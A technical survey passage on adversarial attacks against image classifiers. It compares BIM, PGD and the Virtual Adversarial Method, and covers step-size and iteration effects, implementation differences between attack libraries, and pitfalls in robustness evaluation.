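*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that a whole image can also cycle. This often happens when the step size is fixed and the image is robust, because the projection keeps pushing the attack back into the box. Each point depends only on the one before, so an attack that returns exactly to an earlier point repeats the same path forever. Stopping there gives the same robustness result as running every step, and reduces computation by up to 96%, depending on the model.

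### Results on ImageNet

In the comparison on Inception v3, BIM led FGSM up to a budget ε of about 48, then lost its lead because it stopped improving. Its perturbations are finer than FGSM's and leave the picture recognisable. At ε = 32, some of its results did not reach the edge of the box of allowed perturbations.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", the companion study by Kurakin and colleagues, gives exact figures for the same type of network. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 78.3%. The study also covers the repeated least-likely-class attack, which uses the same α, T and clipping as BIM. Kurakin and colleagues designed this attack because ImageNet has many similar classes, and turning one breed of sled dog into another isn't very interesting.

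| ε | Accuracy under BIM | Accuracy under the least-likely-class version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 25.9% | 0.7% |

FGSM left accuracy at roughly 31–37% for budgets between 2 and 32, so BIM's advantage is fairly modest by this measure. The advantage is much larger if the attack must also keep the correct label out of the model's top five guesses. In a test on 1,000 images at ε = 16, FGSM made the top guess wrong for 65% of images and all five guesses wrong for 46%. BIM did so for 78% and 76%.

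A failed attack can be misleading, as the least-likely-class column shows. At ε = 16, BIM failed on about a quarter of the images, even though the same loop, with the same step size and number of steps, could fool the model on them by following a different loss. One possible cause is that the model is overconfident, which makes the gradient of BIM's loss vanish, as in the CIFAR-10 case that Croce and Hein fixed. The loss for an unlikely class still has a large gradient in such a model.

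### The printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier that sees them through a camera. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and without carefully controlling the angle or distance. Software then used QR codes in the corners of each page to crop the images out of the photographs, and passed them to Inception v3.

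Kurakin and colleagues mainly measure the destruction rate. This is the share of successfully attacked images that the model classifies correctly again after they are printed and photographed, counting only images it classified correctly when clean. They used 102 images for each combination of attack and budget. In one set of tests they picked the images at random, and in the other they kept only images on which the attack had succeeded in digital form, with a predicted probability of at least 0.8 for the wrong class.

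| ε | FGSM, random | BIM, random | Least likely class, random | FGSM, selected | BIM, selected | Least likely class, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% | 49.5% | 80.8% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 77.5% | 91.9% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% | 14.6% | 64.7% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

FGSM's cruder perturbations survived best in every row. With so few images, a gap of a few points means little, but many of these gaps are much larger.

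The camera reversed the ranking of the attacks. On the digital versions of the random images at ε = 16, accuracy was 36.3% under FGSM, 28.4% under BIM and 1.0% under the least-likely-class method. On the photographs it was 36.4%, 49.0% and 60.0%. A tester who chose an attack by its digital results would have picked the one that worked worst on paper. (Iterative examples also tend to transfer less well to other models, which a later section covers.)

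Kurakin and colleagues think the iterative perturbations are more subtle and so more easily lost when the image is photographed. Their tests with simulated transformations fit this explanation. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples at ε = 16, but blur, noise and JPEG compression, which damage fine detail, destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative examples.

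Selecting images on which the attack had worked with high confidence helped FGSM but made both iterative methods more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes that don't survive printing.

### Different attacks called BIM

Later authors have used the name BIM for attacks that differ from the 2016 method in important ways.

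Some versions don't clip at each step. Dong and colleagues write the loop without clipping and say that one can either add it or set α = ε/T. With that step size, no pixel can change by more than ε in total. But a pixel changes by the full ε only if its derivative has the same sign at every step, and a single reversal leaves it 2α short. Dong and colleagues report that iterative FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 100% of their test images, while the 2016 figures at ε = 16 imply a success rate of about 67% on images the network had classified correctly. The 2016 rule allows more total movement, which should have favoured the older attack, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps the choice of images or a detail of the code.

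Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, also define BIM with α = ε/T and no clipping between steps. They ran 100 steps of size 1, then clipped the final images to a series of limits from 0 to 150 to compare attacks at the same amount of visible change. The aim is reasonable, but clipping at the end doesn't give the same result as running BIM at each limit. For a limit of 5, most of the gradients come from points well outside the box, and the clipped image may be a poor choice within it.

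*Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) gives a formula for BIM that adds each clipped step to the original image instead of the current one. Implemented as printed, the formula would produce a very weak attack, because the steps would not accumulate and no pixel could move by more than α. The surrounding text describes the usual attack, so this is probably a notation error.

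The version in *Progressive Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning as a Service* (2020) stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input. This doesn't change the success rate on the attacked model, but its examples have only just crossed into the wrong class, and a small disturbance may push them back.

Kurakin and colleagues present BIM as an untargeted attack and the version that aims at the least likely class as a separate method. Nicolae and colleagues incorrectly write that the original BIM aims at the least likely class. At ε = 16 on ImageNet, the reported accuracy is 25.9% under BIM and 0.7% under the least-likely-class method.

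Two results listed as "BIM, ε = 8" can come from attacks with very different step settings. *Decoupled Networks* (2018) tests image classifiers with BIM at ε = 8, using 20 steps of size 2. A pixel can reach one edge of the box in four steps, cross to the other edge in the next eight, and return in the last eight. At the same ε, the 2016 rule gives ten steps of size 1, which are too few to cross the box from one edge to the other.

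### BIM and PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the standard attack for adversarial training, is almost the same algorithm as BIM. Mądry and colleagues describe multi-step FGSM as essentially projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss, which is equivalent to gradient ascent on the loss. The practical difference is that PGD starts from a random point in the box, while BIM starts from the original image.

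A random start lets the tester run the attack many times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. They found many maxima with very similar losses, which suggested that restarts would add little. But small differences in loss can still decide the label. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy under a 40-step attack was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with 20 starts.

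Starting off-centre also makes the condition on αT stricter, because a pixel that begins at one edge must move 2ε to reach the other. The MNIST attack used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so a pixel could move at most 1.33ε. For any given edge, about a third of the pixels start too far away to reach it.

In the CleverHans library (described in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), BIM and PGD are separate attacks with the same three main settings. PGD also has a switch for the random start, and when the switch is off, PGD is the same as BIM. Users can set the random start's maximum distance from the original input, which is ε by default. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, turns PGD's random start on by default.

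Nicolae and colleagues implement BIM as L∞ PGD without a random start. In their section on PGD, they call projection the main difference between the two attacks, although their earlier description of BIM also includes projection at every step. *Progressive Defense* instead describes PGD as simply BIM with more iterations.

The table compares the reach of the attacks for which the step size and number of steps are known.

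| Source and attack | Start | ε | α | T | αT as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, BIM | Original | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 1.25 |
| *Decoupled Networks*, BIM | Original | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5 |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD on MNIST | Random | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD for CIFAR-10 training | Random | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, hardest PGD test on CIFAR-10 | Random | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5 |
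| Torchattacks, PGD defaults | Random | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5 |

Differences in code can matter as much as differences in settings. AttackBench scores each implementation from 0 to 100, where 100 means that it always finds a perturbation as small as the best one found by any attack in the benchmark. On CIFAR-10, Foolbox's BIM scored 94.6 under L∞, among the five best attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's BIM scored 22.6 under L2, the lowest L2 score. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the norms differ. Nicolae and colleagues describe the Toolbox's BIM as an L∞ attack, and sign steps use an L2 budget inefficiently, which might explain the low score.

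The cause is clearer for APGD, a relative of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The toolbox's version scored about 26 under L1, compared with 90.9 for the original code. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, which was five in the toolbox and one in the original. The extra starts used up the fixed allowance of model evaluations before the attack could try smaller budgets. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking an implementation carefully before relying on it.

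*A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) describes how DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, made attacks look weaker than they were. Its developers had rewritten the attacks themselves. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, they reported success rates of 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD, where earlier work had reported 100%. Their FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's own version reached 66% on the same model. A reader of the DEEPSEC figures could easily have concluded that about a quarter of the digits were safe from BIM.

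## The Virtual Adversarial Method: attacking without a label

FGM and BIM work by raising the loss for one class, so they need a label, although the model's own prediction can serve as one. The Virtual Adversarial Method (VAM) uses no label. It searches for the small change to the input that most alters the model's output probabilities across all classes. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for training classifiers when most of the images have no label. Software libraries later offered the same calculation as an attack, and some of its weaknesses as an attack arise because it was designed for training.

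### Measuring a change in the output

VAM measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If p₁, …, p_C are the class probabilities for the original image and q₁, …, q_C are those for the changed one,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), summed over all C classes

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The attack problem is then

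maximise KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

"Virtual" refers to the labels, because the method uses the model's current output in place of the missing true label. The perturbation therefore contains no information about the true label beyond what the model already predicts, so label leaking can't occur.

A perturbation can cause a large divergence without causing a wrong answer. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90. If a perturbation lowers this to 0.80, the divergence is 0.037. If another perturbation raises it to 0.98, the divergence is 0.084. The second perturbation causes the larger divergence, although it only makes the model more confident in the right answer.

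### Why the first gradient is zero

VAM can't follow the gradient at the original image as FGM does, because the divergence is at its minimum when δ = 0 and its gradient there is therefore zero. Computed directly, the gradient at δ = 0 is −Σ pᵢ ∇ log pᵢ = −Σ ∇pᵢ, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

The first useful information is in the second derivatives. For a small perturbation,

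KL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, a square table with one row and one column for each pixel value. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the derivative for value i changes as value j changes. The expression δᵀHδ adds up Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs.

An eigenvector of H is a direction u that H only scales, so that Hu = λu for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Among perturbations of length ε, δᵀHδ is largest when δ lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. If u is that eigenvector with unit length, the best perturbation is δ = εu, which causes a divergence of about ½ε²λ₁. Doubling a small ε quadruples this divergence but only doubles the linear term in FGM.

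Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, use the fact that this Hessian is the Fisher information matrix, a standard object in statistics:

H = Σ pᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ = ∇ₓ log pᵢ

H has one term per class, and the weighted gradients pᵢgᵢ add up to zero, so H has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values and ten classes, at most nine independent directions affect the divergence at this order.

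### The algorithm

A 299 × 299 colour image, the input size for Inception v3, has 268,203 values. The Hessian with respect to these values has about 72 billion entries, too many to compute and store for every image. Miyato and colleagues avoid computing it by using two old numerical methods.

Power iteration finds the top eigenvector u of H by starting with a random vector d, then repeatedly multiplying it by H and rescaling it to length 1. Any d is a mixture of eigenvectors, and each multiplication scales the part along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue. The part along u therefore grows by a factor of λ₁/λ₂ each time, relative to the part along the second eigenvector. A hundredfold relative increase takes two multiplications if this ratio is 10 and about 48 if it is 1.1.

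The other method, finite differences, estimates Hd without computing H. The product Hd is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves along d. The method moves the image a small distance ξ along d, computes the gradient there, subtracts the gradient at the original image and divides by ξ. The gradient at the original image is zero, and the rescaling makes the division unnecessary, so only the gradient at the shifted image has to be computed.

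The whole attack is short:

1. Draw a random vector d and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) with respect to δ, at δ = ξd.
3. Scale this gradient to length 1 and call it d.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until they have run K times.
5. Return x + εd, clipped to the valid pixel range.

Each iteration needs one backpropagation, so the attack needs K, compared with one for FGM. (Miyato and colleagues note that one can also compute Hd exactly, but the deep-learning software of 2015 made this awkward.)

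VAM's K iterations only refine the direction d, using gradients taken at a distance ξ from the image, whereas each of BIM's T iterations moves the image itself. Once d has converged, further iterations change nothing. The attack then takes a single step of length ε, so it shares FGM's weakness at larger distances.

Zhao and colleagues suggest an iterative version that takes a short step, computes a new eigenvector at the new point and repeats. A simpler way to maximise the divergence from the original output is to take a small random step and then run an ordinary PGD loop. The loop needs the random step because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the original image, but generally not away from it.

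### The sign problem

The two-class model from the section on FGM shows what VAM does. The logit is z = 0.6, and its gradient with respect to the three pixels is w = (2, −1, 0.5). The first class has probability p = 0.646. For a model like this, in which the logit is exactly linear, the class gradients are (1 − p)w and −pw, and the Hessian works out as

H = p(1 − p) wwᵀ

Multiplying by any d gives p(1 − p)(w · d)w, which is a multiple of w, so one iteration finds the right line from any random start. The approximate divergence is ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖², as Miyato and colleagues give for logistic regression.

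But the sign of the result is the sign of w · d, and d is random. Half of all runs return εw/‖w‖ and the other half return the opposite. With ε = 0.3, the two outcomes are:

| Perturbation | New z | Probability of the first class | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.262, 0.131, −0.065) | −0.087 | 0.478 | 0.057 |
| (0.262, −0.131, 0.065) | 1.287 | 0.784 | 0.050 |

The first perturbation changes the predicted class, and the second pushes the image deeper into its original class. The quadratic approximation is the same for both, because reversing δ leaves δᵀHδ unchanged at 0.054. More iterations don't help, because H has no negative eigenvalues, so multiplying d by H never reverses the part of d along u.

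This can badly distort a robustness test. If the correct sign would fool such a model on 80% of images, a single run with a random sign fools it on about 40%. The tester then reports 60% robust accuracy instead of 20%. Restarting helps slowly, since it takes five random starts to have a 97% chance of including the correct sign at least once.

It is easier to try both signs, which takes one extra forward pass. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, keep whichever sign gives the larger divergence, which still requires no label. They prove that in the two-class linear case, for a small enough ε, this is always the sign that points towards the decision boundary. The difference between the two divergences is approximately

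⅓ p(1 − p)(2p − 1) ε³‖w‖³

where p is the probability of the predicted class. For the model in the table this comes to 0.0072, close to the true difference of 0.0069. Zhao and colleagues instead reverse the perturbation if it has failed to raise the loss for the correct label.

Kim and colleagues warn that in a deep network even the direction with the larger divergence can point away from the boundary, because the class probabilities fluctuate locally. A tester can avoid choosing between the signs by running the model on both images and counting the attack as successful if either one is misclassified.

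In this example, VAM with the right sign gives the same perturbation as L2 FGM. FGM with the predicted label needs no true label and takes one backpropagation, and its sign is always right. So VAM could only have an advantage as an attack on models with more classes, where H combines several gradients.

### How small ξ can be

In the follow-up paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) set ξ to 10⁻⁶ in all their experiments. In exact arithmetic, a smaller ξ gives a better estimate of Hd, but neural networks usually run in single precision, which stores only about seven significant digits.

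The first difficulty is that rounding can erase VAM's gradient when the model's prediction is confident. In the two-class model, the gradient in line 2 of the algorithm is (q − p)w, where q is the probability after the tiny step, and q − p is about p(1 − p)ξ(w · d). For p = 0.99, w · d = 1 and ξ = 10⁻⁶, this difference is about 10⁻⁸. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer will usually store p and q as the same number. FGM with the predicted label multiplies w by 1 − p, which is 0.01 here, so it avoids this problem. VAM's gradient therefore rounds to zero at much lower confidence than FGM's.

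Rounding can also erase the step when it is added to the image. A vector of length 10⁻⁶ spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph changes a typical value by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. For pixel values between 0.5 and 1, single precision rounds away about nine in ten of these changes. For a 299 × 299 image, the typical change is ten times smaller, and practically all changes to pixel values in that range are rounded away.

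If the gradient consists of rounding errors instead of exact zeros, line 3 scales the errors up to full length and the attack adds nearly random noise. In both cases, the output looks like a normal failed attack.

Increasing ξ fixes the rounding problem. This does no harm in the two-class linear model, where the gradient lies along w at any distance, but in a deep network a large ξ means the gradient is measured too far from the image. A quick check is to run the attack from two random starts and compare the directions, which should be nearly identical or nearly opposite. If they are not, either rounding errors dominate or K is too small to separate the top eigenvector from the others.

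### What the training results do and don't support

Virtual adversarial training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on labelled images. The penalty is the average divergence that VAM perturbations cause, and it trains the model to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Since the penalty needs no labels, the training can also use unlabelled images.

Most of the published evidence about VAM's settings comes from this use. Miyato and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 4,000 labelled images and the rest unlabelled. Test error was 14.18% with K = 1, 14.19% with K = 2 and 14.25% with K = 4, differences well within the variation between runs. On a smaller network, however, using the gradient reduced the error from 18.56% with random perturbations to 14.87% with virtual adversarial training.

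Miyato and colleagues conclude that λ₁ must have been much larger than λ₂ in their networks. They warn that this is not guaranteed for other models and data sets, where one iteration (K = 1) may be too few. In their earlier experiments on synthetic data, they trained with one iteration but used five to measure how smooth the finished model was.

These error rates, measured on unaltered test images, show that one iteration is enough for training, which is less demanding than finding the worst perturbation for a given image. Training draws a new random d every time, so errors in direction tend to average out. The random sign is also harmless, because training aims to flatten the output on both sides of the image. The measured divergence is more relevant to attacks. It rose sharply from K = 0 to K = 1 and then levelled off, but a larger divergence does not necessarily mean more wrong labels.

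Kim and colleagues report that choosing the sign improves training. They tested this together with a second change, which uses the perturbations to create artificial images near the decision boundary, so their results don't show how much choosing the sign contributed.

The choice of ε transfers even less well. Miyato and colleagues picked the ε that gave the lowest error on validation images. They fixed the weight of the penalty at 1 because, for small ε, the penalty is proportional to the weight times ε², so tuning both would be redundant. The best ε for supervised training on MNIST was 2.0. For CIFAR-10, the best ε produced images that they describe as "on the verge of total corruption". Kim and colleagues, who trained on MNIST with 100 labels, got 98.89% accuracy at ε = 1.5 and 95.65% at ε = 4. In an attack, ε is part of the threat model and shouldn't be chosen for its effect on the accuracy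 of a trained classifier.

The 2017 study includes one test of VAM as an attack. Miyato and colleagues used VAM to perturb CIFAR-10 images against two networks, one trained with the penalty and one without, and tested both networks on each set of images. At ε of about 1, where people could still just about recognise the images, the network trained with the penalty made far fewer errors. But that network had trained against VAM, so the same objection applies as to the early tests of FGSM-trained networks with FGSM.

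### Differences between implementations

CleverHans follows the algorithm above, with one backpropagation per iteration. Its defaults are ε = 2.0 in L2, ξ = 10⁻⁶ and one iteration. It computes in single precision by default and doesn't check the sign, so both problems described here can affect it. It clips the result only if the user supplies the pixel range.

Versions meant for training have similar defaults. PyTorch Adapt's *vat loss* uses one iteration and ξ = 10⁻⁶, but an ε of 8.0. TensorFlow also defaults to one iteration, and its parameter for ξ is "approx_difference".

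The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documents a different procedure. It starts from a random d of length 1 and computes the divergence at x + d, then changes one input value at a time by ξ and recomputes the divergence to estimate each derivative. One iteration therefore takes 3,073 evaluations of the divergence on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 268,204 on a 299 × 299 colour image. But the procedure needs only the model's output probabilities, so it works without access to gradients.

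The results can also differ. The Toolbox measures the gradient at a distance of 1 from the image, whatever ε is. If ε = 0.1, that is ten times farther than the attack is allowed to go. The Toolbox also adds the estimated gradient to the old d before rescaling, whereas power iteration discards the old d. When the model is confident and the gradient is small, d therefore stays close to its random start. A gradient of length 0.01 turns d by less than one degree, so after one iteration the attack is still essentially random noise.

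Nicolae and colleagues write that their version of the method is "not intended to create adversarial samples resulting in misclassification", but to provide training data that makes a model's output smoother. The library nevertheless lists it among its attacks, so a user who hasn't read this could easily include it in a robustness test.

### Converting between L2 and L∞ budgets

VAM has an L2 budget, while FGSM and BIM have L∞ budgets. If each of an image's n values changes by e, the perturbation has L2 length e√n, so an L2 budget of ε spread evenly over the image changes each value by ε/√n.

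| Image | Values | L2 length if every value changes by 8/255 | Change per value if an L2 budget of 2.0 is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.88 | 18.2/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 9.2/255 |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 | 16.2 | 0.98/255 |

CleverHans's default ε of 2.0 is large for small images of digits. Spread evenly over a 299 × 299 photograph, it changes each pixel value by slightly less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A tester who runs VAM at ε = 2.0 and BIM at 8/255 on such photographs allows BIM a perturbation up to eight times as long.

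Setting VAM's budget to 16.2 doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the two allowed regions have different shapes. An L2 budget of 16.2 permits every perturbation in the L∞ box, but it also permits turning 87 black pixels completely white and leaving the rest of the image alone. To keep every permitted perturbation inside the box, the L2 budget can be no larger than 8/255, or 0.031. No L2 budget permits exactly the same perturbations as the L∞ box, so the sound comparison for VAM is with other L2 attacks.

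### Results as an attack

Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, give one of the few direct measurements. They attacked simple convolutional classifiers with methods based on CleverHans, as part of testing a defence that detects and repairs adversarial images. Before the defence, the accuracies were:

| Data set | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD | VAM |
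|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 12% | 2% | 2% | 32% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89% | 11% | 7% | 7% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 30% | 20% | 6% | 45% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87% | 34% | 16% | 13% | 67% |

VAM was the weakest attack on every data set. A single step with a random sign could be expected to do poorly, but the comparison can't confirm that this was the cause, because the other attacks used L∞ budgets and Santhanam and Grnarova leave the settings to their code and supplementary material. Papernot and colleagues ask CleverHans users to report the library version and all attack settings alongside their results.

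VAM caused errors on about two-thirds of the MNIST images that the classifier had got right, so a random sign doesn't limit the success rate to half when there are ten classes. Moving away from one wrong class can bring the image closer to another.

Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing their sign-corrected version with L2 FGM. For each image, they used binary search to find the smallest step that fooled the network. On MNIST, this step averaged 1.80 along the eigenvector and 2.11 along the gradient. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10 (1.06 and 1.11) and smaller still on ImageNet (0.47 and 0.48). Success rates were also close, at 97.85% and 95.21% on CIFAR-10 and 100% for both methods on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that eigenvectors describe a model's weaknesses better than gradients do. But the advantage is slight on photographs, and the eigenvector method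 takes more computation.

Much of that computation comes from how they calculate Hd, which uses a separate gradient for each class. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, power iteration took 48 seconds. Randomly sampling a fifth of the classes reduced this to about 3 seconds. The finite-difference method of Miyato and colleagues needs only one backpropagation per iteration, however many classes there are.

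Zhao and colleagues found that, across 800 randomly chosen images, the smallest successful perturbation shrank steadily as the logarithm of the eigenvalue λ₁ rose. They also trained a detector that recognises adversarial images from their largest eigenvalues.

Researchers still use both the attack and the idea behind it. Goyal and Chaudhari include VAM among the older attacks they compare with their Binary Iterative Method, which a later section covers. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses the top eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, in this case to generate training examples. Instead of using power iteration, it computes the eigenvector exactly from a much smaller matrix with one row and one column per class (10 × 10 for ten classes), so it needs neither ξ nor K. The eigenvector's sign is still arbitrary, so anyone using it to attack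 a model would have to test both signs.

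## How step size and iteration count change the result on the attacked model

After choosing the norm, budget and loss, the tester still has to set a step size α and an iteration count T for BIM and PGD. The product αT must be large enough for a pixel to cross the allowed box, but even then the attack can stop well short of the highest loss.

### An example with two variables

Suppose an image has only two pixels, u and v, and the loss is

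−10(u − v)² − (u + v − 2)²

The loss is highest at (1, 1), where it is 0. It falls slowly along the line u = v and steeply on either side of it, so its graph is a narrow ridge. The attack starts at (0, 0.5), where the loss is −4.75, and may change each pixel by up to 1. The maximum is therefore within this budget, and clipping does not change any of the runs below.

The derivatives are −20(u − v) − 2(u + v − 2) for u and 20(u − v) − 2(u + v − 2) for v. At the start they are 13 and −7, so a sign step with α = 0.1 raises u and lowers v, giving (0.1, 0.4). The next step gives (0.2, 0.3). Both derivatives are then positive, and the attack moves along the ridge to (0.5, 0.6), where the derivatives are 3.8 and −0.2. The sign step doesn't depend on the derivatives' sizes, so it moves both pixels by 0.1, to (0.6, 0.5). There the derivatives are −0.2 and 3.8, so the next step returns to (0.5, 0.6).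 The attack alternates between these two points for as long as it runs, at a loss of −0.91.

With α = 0.01, the attack gets much closer. It reaches (0.95, 0.96) after 95 steps, then alternates between that point and (0.96, 0.95), at a loss of −0.0091.

| Step size α | Loss after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.75 | −4.75 | −4.75 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
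| 0.01 | −3.15 | −0.91 | −0.0091 |

The best step size α depends on the number of iterations T, because large steps oscillate and small steps need more iterations. A step of 0.1 works better than 0.01 at 10 iterations, equally well at 50, and worse at 100. A step of 0.5 is useless at any T because it jumps over the ridge to (0.5, 0) and back.

The perfect score for α = 0.25 is luck, because the first step lands exactly on the ridge, at (0.25, 0.25), and three more steps lead to the maximum. When the attack starts at (0, 0.4), the same step size ends up alternating between losses of −0.46 and −1.96. A step size that works perfectly on one image can therefore do badly on a similar one.

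*Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) explains the problem in terms of ordinary gradient ascent. A sign step is the same as a gradient step in which each pixel has its own step size, α divided by the absolute value of its derivative. As a derivative shrinks near a maximum, that pixel's step size grows, so the movement never gets smaller. The paper notes that the attack no longer moves in the direction of steepest ascent, and that nobody knows whether it converges even on convex problems. In the example, the loss is concave, which is the easy case for maximisation, yet the attack doesn't converge with α = 0.1. BIM has this problem because it keeps α constant, and the obvious remedy is to shrink α during the run. The Binary Iterative Method of 2026, a different attack despite the similar name, does so on a fixed schedule, and Auto-PGD does so in response to the attack's progress.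 Later sections cover both.

### More iterations and more starts

On a model with a well-behaved loss, adding iterations and restarts lowers the measured accuracy by a few points. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network with four combinations, all with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01:

| Iterations T | Random starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
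| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Going from 40 to 100 iterations is the improvement that takes the least extra compute. Part of the gain may come from the fact that 40 steps are too few to cross the box, while 100 are enough.

On Madry et al.'s CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. They reported that other settings made no significant difference. Croce and Hein later attacked the public version of this model with 100 iterations and five starts, which lowered accuracy to 44.8% with the best of three step sizes. AutoAttack reduced this only to 44.0%. So 20 well-chosen steps were nearly enough for this model, but that doesn't make 20 steps a safe default for others.

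### Three step sizes on 43 models

In the broadest comparison of fixed step sizes, Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 models with L∞ defences, using steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with 100 iterations and five starts. With the cross-entropy loss, the results for the best and worst step sizes differed by at most about 3 points on 32 of the models, and by more than 5 points on eight.

The table shows selected CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, including some of the worst cases. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a better estimate of true robust accuracy.

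| Defence | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.0% |
| "Free" adversarial training | 44.5% | 45.6% | 48.8% | 41.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.9% | 1.9% | 9.7% | 0.3% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Feature scattering | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.7% | 71.4% | 62.5% | 36.5% |

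The best step size depends on the model. A step of 2ε is the worst choice for the first three models and the best for the other three, where it beats ε/10 by about 9 to 13 points.

With a step as large as α = 2ε, clipping puts every pixel with a nonzero derivative at one edge of its interval. The attack therefore moves only between corners of the box, and the gradient at each corner determines the next. Croce and Hein call this an "informed random search" and think it works better when a defence has distorted the loss so much that following the gradient in small steps fails. If a huge step beats all the moderate ones, the tester should suspect that the gradients are unreliable.

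Tuning the step size α also has limits. On the feature-scattering model, the best α lowers the measured accuracy by 10 points, but AutoAttack lowers it another 21 points using other losses and other kinds of attack.

Averaged over all 43 models, the choice between a fixed and an adaptive step size seems to matter less. The best fixed-step version, with a step of ε/4 and a momentum term that carries over part of the previous step, left the models with 54.84% accuracy, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, reports similar results. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, with an allowance of about 1,000 steps per image, FGSM scored 62.9 out of 100, Foolbox's BIM 94.6 and the winning attack 97.6. No attack that came first in any AttackBench ranking used a fixed step size, but most of the gain over FGSM comes from taking many steps.

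Averages help little when testing a single model, because the tester can't know in advance whether it is one of the eight. Croce and Hein stress that the best version of PGD varies with the classifier. Zarras et al. (2025) ran FGSM, PGD and two other attacks on five small and medium-sized networks in *Testing the limits*, and they likewise advise testers to adapt the attack's parameters to each architecture.

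### The logit pairing case

Weak attack settings made an almost undefended model look robust when logit pairing was tested. Logit pairing adds a penalty during training when the network's logits differ between two paired images. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) paired each clean image with its adversarial version and reported that accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. It also reported that pairing clean images with each other was competitive with adversarial training on two data sets. If that result had held up, clean pairing would have saved a lot of computation, because it needs no adversarial examples during training.

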